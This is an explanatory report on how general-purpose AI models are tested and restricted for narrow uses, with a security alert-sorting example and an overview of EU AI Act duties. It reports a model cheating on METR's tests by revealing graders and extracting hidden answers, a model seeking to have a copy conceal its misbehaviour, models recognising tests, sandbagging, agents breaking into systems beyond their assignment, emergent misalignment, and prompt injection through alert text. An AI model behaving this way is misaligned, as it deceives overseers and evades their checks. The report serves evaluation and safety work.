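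Engineers met a similar difficulty before language models existed. Some standards, including one for cars, allow a supplier to analyse a part's safety without knowing where a manufacturer will use it. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, give the example of an electric motor. A car might have a motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The team found it harder to analyse all the possible layouts than one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor's few layouts.

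### What testers do instead

The most common tests are capability benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. They are cheap to run and let people compare models, but it is often unclear what they measure. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 62 per cent. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can also find shortcuts to the right option. Once most models score near the maximum, a benchmark no longer shows which is better.

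Other tests look for specific dangerous abilities. Testers start from a harm, such as a cyber-attack on a power grid, and check whether the model can carry out or help with the steps. Developers often set thresholds in advance. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, set thresholds for biological threats, cyber-attacks, faster AI research and a model's ability to acquire resources to run more copies of itself.

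Naming the harm gives these tests a target, but they can miss any harm that nobody named. Testers also cannot safely let a model help with a real weapon, so they use harmless substitutes. The results are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies put extra safeguards on models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

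In red-teaming, experts try to provoke failures by any means they can think of. They can change their approach as they learn how the model responds, which a fixed benchmark doesn't allow. Their findings depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible. A failure found by a red team is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, especially if the team had little time or limited access.

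Trials with users, such as the two biology trials with beginners, measure what people achieve with a model's help, which a benchmark score doesn't show. But these trials are slow, and developers had replaced the models used in the laboratory trial by the time its results came out.

Testers can also evaluate the finished product. A company that buys the alert sorter can try it on its own alerts, just as it would try an intrusion detector on its own network. This restores all three of Wang and colleagues' properties, because the vendor has chosen a task. But each product needs its own test, and the model's provider can't run these tests in advance for customers it doesn't yet have.

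### Elicitation

The result of a capability test depends on how well the testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. This effort is called elicitation.

If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the ability to do it. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may instead have refused, misunderstood the request, or needed more time or a web browser. It may also have done worse on the test than it could have. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has been observed in experiments.

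Testers may also have stopped too early. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of writing a working computer attack on each attempt (an invented figure). A tester who makes ten independent attempts has an 82 per cent chance of seeing them all fail. A criminal who makes 200 has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success, and can usually tell easily which attempt worked.

Good testers try to rule out these explanations. They rewrite the prompts, add tools, and fine-tune the model on similar tasks to see whether a little training brings out the ability. They can also have the developer switch off its filters, as OpenAI did for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Testers should match their effort to the attackers they are worried about. An afternoon with a chat window may show what a casual attacker could do, but not what a government with its own engineers could.

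Some developers and researchers want to use testers' failed attempts to elicit harmful behaviour as evidence in safety cases. McDermid and colleagues describe one proposed argument, "inability", that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A failed attempt supports only the weaker claim that these testers could not get the model to cause such an outcome with the time, tools and access they had. Even that claim becomes less useful after release, because users may find better prompts and build better tools for the same model.

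### One model, two harnesses

A case from September 2026 shows how much the harness, the software around a model, can affect its score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and it loses marks for taking more actions than people do. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

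The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction) so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
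|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The reasoning setting hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did far better with the adapter than it ever did with the Standard harness.

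OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest that the complaint was justified.

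Both of Astra's scores are useful. ARC Prize compares companies' models with the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do should give more weight to the higher score, since OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. A company building on the model needs a score from a harness like its own.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. But as ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so neither score is much evidence of how well a model does open-ended work.

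### How to score a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model can complete half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same harness.

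When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

The highest figure is the least believable, because finding an answer key doesn't show that the model could have done the task. Counting every cheat as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different result from the same tasks.

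METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The lowest figure fits that conclusion, since it puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. The conclusion is plausible, though it relies less on METR's own measurement than a reader might expect from an independent evaluation.

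OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to tell a test from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

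Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. In June, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also reasoned about their scorer.

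This is good evidence that current models reason about being tested, but much weaker evidence of how much that changes the results, and METR gives no estimate. The direction of the change is also unclear. A model that recognises a test might behave better or perform below its ability. It might also behave more recklessly because it treats the situation as unreal, as AISI's agents may have done.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An outside tester who sees only the finished model cannot tell good behaviour from successful concealment. METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

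One partial remedy is to read the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI let METR do. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not penalising this reasoning in training, because penalising undesirable reasoning might only teach the model not to write it down.

### The gap between tests and use

A model can do well in a test and badly in use even if it doesn't detect the test. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap". In one study they describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company could easily make this change to a chatbot to please its customers, and rerunning the benchmarks would not reveal the harm.

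Another study covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave some answers that were clinically unsafe or ambiguous. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor substitute for checking the answers patients receive. The study doesn't show that the models were worse than the available alternative, which might have been a search engine or a long wait for a doctor.

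Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a general-purpose system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Engineers in older safety-critical industries, by contrast, often have to meet numerical reliability limits.

### Predicting performance from ability profiles

New tasks may mostly require familiar abilities. If testers can measure a model's abilities and work out what a new task requires, they may be able to predict how well the model will do without testing it on that task.

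*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions on these scales, drawn from 20 benchmarks and covering 63 tasks, and then tested 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

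In a simplified example, a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on the same scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably get the question wrong, because the second demand is well above its second ability. Comparing demands with abilities in this way both predicts the failure and explains it. An average score can do neither, because a score of 80 per cent on a mathematics benchmark gives the same estimate for the easiest question as for the hardest.

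To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model on the graded questions. They scored each program by its AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. The AUROC averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively.

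These are impressive results for a method that uses only 19 numbers per question (the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess). They suggest that a company could estimate a model's overall accuracy on a new set of questions fairly well. The method is less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer, because on an unfamiliar benchmark, given one right answer and one wrong one, the program would rank the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time.

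On unfamiliar benchmarks, the predictions also worsened more for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, against 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of varied and very difficult questions, which better data could fix. They may be right, but they have not yet shown this. The most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now well behind the leading models. These figures come from the 2025 preprint, and Nature published a version of the study in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

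Later studies had mixed results. *Beyond Scores* (2026) used finer-grained ability profiles to predict how 41 models would do on unseen mathematics questions and reports average AUROC values between 0.80 and 0.89. Those questions came from the same benchmarks used to measure the abilities, which made prediction easier. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether several methods could predict the abilities of newer models half a year ahead. The errors varied a lot between periods, and one method underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models that appeared in early 2025 because it was calibrated on older models that had been trained differently.

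Agent tasks are a harder test, and Zhou and colleagues included few of them. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests should predict success at agent tasks, because ordinary benchmarks already measure the abilities involved. Fixing software, for example, requires planning, writing code and checking it. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) tested a similar idea on simulated banking tasks. Ability profiles partly explained how well the agents carried out the various steps, but some models did consistently better or worse than their profiles suggested. Predictions improved when the researchers added information about how the agents had acted during the tasks, which a tester can get only by running the tasks.

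Even a perfect ability profile would not cover how a model tends to behave. It might have predicted that OpenAI's agents could break into a company's systems, but not that they would do so to pass a test. Zhou and colleagues suggest that others could add scales for such tendencies. For now, profiles are most useful once a deployer has chosen a task, because they can help the deployer rule out unsuitable models before paying for a full trial.

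### What a test report can support

A good test report on a narrow system can support a claim about how often the system fails. A report on a general-purpose model can show that the model has certain abilities and describe how it behaved under stated conditions, but it cannot give one failure rate for all uses, because the rate would depend on what people do with the model.

| System | What a good report can support | What it leaves open |
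|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | An injury rate on stated roads, compared with human drivers | Other roads, very rare events, later software |
| Intrusion detector | False alarms per day and the share of staged attacks caught on one network | New kinds of attack, other networks |
| General-purpose language model | Tasks it can do, and harmful tasks that testers could not get it to do with a stated effort | Unforeseen uses, better elicitation, conduct when it doesn't expect a test |
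| The same model as alert sorter | An error rate on one customer's alerts with the vendor's instructions and filter in place | What the model could do if those restrictions failed |

The provider's report on the language model cannot replace a test of the alert sorter, because it contains no error rate for that customer's alerts. A good result for the alert sorter also does not show that the underlying model is safe. An assessor of such a product needs both the provider's report and the alert sorter's test results, and should check that they cover the same version of the model.

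The assessor should also find out which harness and reasoning setting the testers used for the provider's report, how many attempts they allowed, whether the safeguards were on, how they scored cheating and whether the developer could veto their conclusions. If the report leaves out the harness, the assessor cannot safely compare its scores with anyone else's.

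## Restricting a general-purpose model to one task

A customer who buys the alert sorter would like to assess it as they would an intrusion detector, by measuring its errors on their own alerts and ignoring what else the language model inside it can do. Testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to Canadian legislators, reproduced on openparliament.ca, gives this approach some support. He said that developers can specialise a large language model until it knows only about some specific questions, and that it then becomes "much more innocuous".

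Whether this is true of a particular product depends on what its restrictions limit. Some affect only the model's behaviour, so that it usually declines other work. Some limit its reach, meaning the data, tools and people its output can affect. Others reduce its underlying ability. A customer can treat the alert sorter as a narrow system if the limits on its reach make even its worst possible output tolerable. Showing that the model itself has become narrow requires evidence of lost ability, which is much harder to get.

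### Instructions, filters and permissions

The outermost restriction is a written instruction to the model, for example to sort security alerts and refuse all other tasks. A vendor can write one in an hour. It limits only the model's behaviour, because the model keeps all its abilities and its connections to other systems.

Models do not reliably follow instructions to stick to one task. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models with one assigned purpose would accept requests within that purpose and refuse others, and even the best fell far short of reliability. Adding short reminders of the instructions or the question to the prompt helped substantially. Newer models may do better. A model that sorts security alerts may also mistake part of its input for an instruction, because the input includes text that attackers wrote, such as email subject lines. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient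 and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) lists this risk, called prompt injection, among the risks of using language models for this work.

An assessor can send the product a few hundred requests outside its task and count how many it answers, then check how many genuine alerts it refuses. The assessor needs to repeat the test when the provider updates the model, because the same instruction may work differently on a new version.

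Filters are separate software that checks what enters or leaves the model. Many are themselves trained models that judge, for example, whether a request concerns weapons. They block some legitimate requests and miss some harmful ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, expect such filters to significantly reduce the success of attacks but not to stop them all.

An engineer can write the alert sorter's output filter, which lets only the permitted labels through, in a few lines of ordinary code and test it thoroughly. But analysts then see "routine" without an explanation. If the vendor adds a field for the model's reasons, free text can get through again and might mislead an analyst or another program that reads it. The filter also doesn't catch permitted labels that are wrong. An assessor can test the filter by bypassing the model and feeding in invalid outputs, such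 as a blank or a long paragraph. Each time, the alert should go to an analyst, and the discarded text should not appear anywhere else that people or programs could act on it.

Limits on tools and permissions restrict what the system can do. The alert sorter only has to read alerts and label them, so its account needs no internet access and no permission to change other systems. If the customer's network enforces these limits, they apply regardless of what the model writes. They also prevent the system from stopping an attack itself, so when it labels an alert urgent at three in the morning, the attack continues until a person responds.

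Permissions fail when a system has more connections than its documentation shows. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started from a package store that OpenAI had left connected. In an ordinary company, the cause is more likely to be an old account with forgotten access rights. An assessor should therefore read the vendor's diagram and also use the system's own account to try each forbidden action in a test environment.

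### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning changes the model but usually leaves most of its other abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier study which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the existing abilities, and that a little more training can bring those abilities back.

Fine-tuning a model for one task requires labelled examples and computing time, and sometimes weakens the model's existing safeguards. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on medical instructions and tested them on two sets of harmful questions. For one model with three billion parameters, the share of questions that received harmful answers rose from 2 to 9 per cent on the first set and from 4.6 to 18.9 per cent on the second. All four models got worse on both sets, although the training was meant only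 to improve their medical answers.

Training on bad examples can do more damage. In 2025 Betley and colleagues, whose study later appeared in Nature, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and expressed a willingness to kill humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked afterwards to show interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the problem was.

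Betley and colleagues did not see the effect in models fine-tuned on secure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it also largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model treats bad work, delivered without warning, as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and then imitates that author on every subject. The 2026 study supports this explanation. It reports a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent.

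Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts and a second language model to score the answers. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs, and three others did so in one. The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided a significant change in alignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned.

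The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is preventable, which seems too strong given their other experiment. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. The test questions about harm were close in subject to the bad advice, so some of the measured misalignment may have been the models doing what they were trained to do. Still, a vendor can't rely on early stopping if the training data is harmful in a field where the product will give advice.

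The alert sorter's vendor would hardly train it on flawed code on purpose. It might, however, train on years of old decisions, including many that tired analysts made carelessly, and these studies don't establish whether that could have a similar effect. An assessor should ask for the same behaviour tests before and after fine-tuning, on many subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied between questions, so a few good answers are weak evidence. The provider's safety report covers only the model as it was before the vendor's fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning can also affect who has which legal duties.)

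### Smaller models and deleted parts

A developer can also use the large model only to build a smaller one, by training the small model on the large model's outputs. This is called distillation. The alert sorter's vendor could have a language model label a million alerts, then train a plain classifier on those labeled alerts. The classifier would produce only a score for each label, so it would be as narrow as the intrusion detector. It would also be faster than a language model. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* reports that existing language-model methods take three to five seconds per alert.

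The small model copies the large one's mistakes, and it may do badly on kinds of attack missing from the million alerts. If the vendor starts from a small language model instead of a plain classifier, the result may also keep that model's general abilities. An assessor should ask what the small model had learned before distillation and test it on unrelated tasks.

Pruning deletes the parts of the large model that contribute least to the chosen task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied both methods and the more basic question of whether a developer can teach a difficult narrow skill without broad training.

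One experiment used an artificial task to compare networks trained on several versions of a problem with networks trained on only one. A network received a string of zeros and ones and had to work out whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four easy versions each used four positions, and the hard version used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five versions, 27 learned the hard one. None of 40 networks trained only on the hard version learned it, even after two billion examples. This is probably because the hard version is easy to build from the four simpler skills but extremely difficult to learn directly.

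If real jobs have this structure, a developer may need to train a broad model first and then narrow it. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars do not have to learn from a broad collection of text. Their result therefore gives a reason why narrow training can fail, but little indication of how often it does.

The researchers then tried to keep one skill and remove another from networks that had learned both. The two skills were often tangled together. After the researchers had pruned as much as they could without losing the first skill, a little training could often bring back part of the second. When they added a stage of training that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero, they could prune these small networks further and could not recover the unwanted skill.

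Pruning also worked better than distillation on two more realistic tasks. One was recognising handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy, where pruning produced smaller networks and needed fewer examples. The other was predicting Python code with a language model of about a billion parameters. After retraining, models with random parts deleted did about as well as models without the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the original model's knowledge of Python was spread widely through it.

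Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned digit and language models could do. The language model might have lost its knowledge of French and chemistry, or kept much of both. A vendor who says "we pruned it to one task" has only described a procedure, so an assessor still needs results from other tasks, including after some further training.

Unlearning is a related method that tries to remove knowledge without making the model smaller. Most developers list what the model should forget. Sasaki and colleagues instead listed what it should keep, such as medicine, and trained it to forget everything else. They minimised a weighted sum:

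L = λF + (1 − λ)R

R measures how badly the model predicts the medical examples. F is the average log-probability the model gives to text it has generated, which is lowest when the model gives every possible next word the same probability. The weight λ sets the balance between R and F. Minimising both preserves the model's medical answers and makes its other output random.

The method worked well on models of one to seven billion parameters. The three-billion-parameter model scored 45 per cent on medical multiple-choice questions, up from 43 per cent, and gave harmful answers to at most 0.2 per cent of questions in each of four hostile test sets. A separate check provided part of this protection by replacing the answer with a fixed refusal whenever the model's output was close to noise. The method appears to suppress other abilities without erasing them.

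*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is hard to certify that unlearning has removed unwanted material, because nobody can easily trace how a trained model has absorbed it. If a model fails a question after unlearning, an assessor should ask how much further training the model would need before it could answer.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by leaving the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed the 8 or 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A less strict version used a trained classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged in the data for the final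 stage of training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original set, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed items that other models could answer without reading the question. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

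O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles also quickly undid the suppression, but it did not restore what the filter had kept out. A vendor fine-tuning a model for an ordinary job could therefore remove a provider's safeguard by accident.

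The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool may therefore regain much of what the filter removed, so filtering helps more when the model's permissions are restricted. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested only multiple-choice answers, and they say that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount of further training in absolute terms.

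Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual medical words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for filtering whole documents. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and no noticeable ability in more distant subjects.

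In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second measure to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and one trained with both measures needed 2.09 million. That is about 20 times as much, but only about 0.01 per cent of the roughly 20 billion tokens in the original training.

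Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million tokens is not directly comparable with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical articles, and its predictions may improve as soon as it picks up the articles' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether larger models could answer questions. An assessor should find out which of these a developer means by "resistant to further training" and look for a test on tasks like those that could cause harm.

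Developers of protein models already rely on filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of ESM3's open version left many viral proteins out of its training data, and that nobody had yet tested how well the effects of such filtering in biological models last through further training.

The main drawback of filtering training data is that only the model's original developer can do it. The alert sorter's vendor would have to train a new model, and would struggle to choose what to leave out because recognising an attack requires some of the same knowledge as carrying one out.

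### Two versions of the alert sorter

Suppose the vendor adds a fourth label, "unsure", to urgent, routine and false, and uses it for any invalid output. The vendor also offers a second version, which uses the same model but can also run commands on the customer's network, such as disconnecting an infected laptop.

An assessor can work out the worst case for the first version without knowing what the model can do, because the model can output only one label per alert, even if it is capable of writing attack code. At worst, it could label every alert urgent and overwhelm the analysts, or label every real attack a false alarm.

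How bad that is depends on what the customer does with the labels. In the design that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes, the label for a false alarm closes the alert, perhaps without any human review, so a missed attack costs much more than an unnecessary escalation. A customer could reduce the damage by having analysts check some of the closed alerts. Security teams often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025). Take a smaller team with 10,000 alerts, 20 of them real, and suppose the model wrongly closes them all. If analysts check 200 random alerts a day and recognise any attack they see, their chance of finding at least one is:

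1 − (1 − 20/10,000)^200 ≈ 0.33

Over seven such days the chance rises to about 94 per cent. The failure could last for days, giving an intruder time to do a lot. The fixed format limits the kinds of harm the system can cause directly, but its accuracy still determines how often attacks get through.

Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for a local test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one dataset and 34 of 35 in another. The second set contained only five attacks, and GPT-5 caught four. Even if those five were a random sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent. The five attacks also came from CICIDS2017, the dataset in which other researchers had found many errors.

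The version that runs commands has no comparable limit. With an unrestricted command line, the model can take a practically endless range of actions and use the result of one to choose the next. The worst case then depends on the model's ability, its tendencies and everything its account can access.

| Test | Labels only | Labels and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The customer's own alerts, plus staged attacks | The same, plus a count of wrong or needless commands |
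| Hostile text in alerts | Does it change the label? | Does it change the label or set off a command? |
| Output check | Feed invalid outputs to the filter | Feed forbidden commands to the program that carries them out |
| Permissions | Confirm that the account can only read alerts and write labels | Try each forbidden action, then trace what every reachable machine can reach |
| The model's abilities | Read the provider's report for background | Test its ability to attack networks, with thorough elicitation |
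| Long tasks | None | Many runs in an isolated copy of the network, some with no permitted solution |
| Shutdown | Switch it off and send analysts the whole queue | Time how long staff take to cut off its access and undo its commands |

The tests include runs with no permitted solution because AI agents at OpenAI and AISI went outside their assignments when a task seemed impossible. If a model stays within its assignment in these runs, that is only weak evidence that it will do so in use, since it may recognise the test.

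An assessor can therefore treat the first version as a narrow system only if software outside the model enforces the format and permissions, no other route can carry the model's text to people or programs that act on it, and the customer can tolerate the worst use of every label. If the vendor serves 500 companies, it should consider the worst case for all of them together, because one faulty model update could hide the same attack from every customer on the same day.

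The vendor could bring back much of the limit on the second version by replacing the command line with a single fixed action. The model might disconnect laptops from an approved list, one at a time and up to three a day, and staff would have a button to reconnect them. The worst it could then do directly in a day would be to take the wrong three laptops offline. The assessor could drop most of the long-task tests, but should repeat the permission tests whenever someone gives the model a new action or adds a machine to the list.

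## Finding which legal duties apply

A company that trains a general-purpose model still has legal duties when the model is restricted to one job. The companies that adapt the model, sell the product and use it may have duties too, so an assessor has to look at both the product and the model inside it.

Some of these companies' duties under the EU AI Act depend on a system's purpose, so a tool for ranking job applicants brings the same duties whether it runs on a short formula or a large language model. Others depend on a model's capability and apply to the developer of a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it. In American and British law, duties depend mostly on purpose and come from older laws on products such as cars and medical devices, although some American states now have laws for the most powerful models.

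### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 6 of the Act makes a system high-risk in either of two ways.

Annex I of the EU AI Act lists existing EU safety laws for products such as lifts, toys, medical devices and cars. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use household gas appliances as an example. Software that tunes combustion to save energy is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not, because a fault would just leave the house cold or raise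 the bill.

The second way is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list covers only particular uses in each area. For example, it includes filtering job applications but not booking interview rooms.

Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026) describes an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. It can cover systems that perform a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents by type. "Narrow" describes the task, so a product that uses a general-purpose model can qualify. The exception does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception must still record its reasons and register the system.

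According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft, companies cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer or by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. The Commission would assess linked systems and agents as a whole if their combined output serves a high-risk purpose.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. The system also has to be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment or has an outside body do it, declares that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark. Most Annex III systems must also be registered in an EU database. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that the documentation is harder to compile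 after development than during it.

Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private companies, including banks that use AI to score borrowers, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

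Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026.

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
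| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

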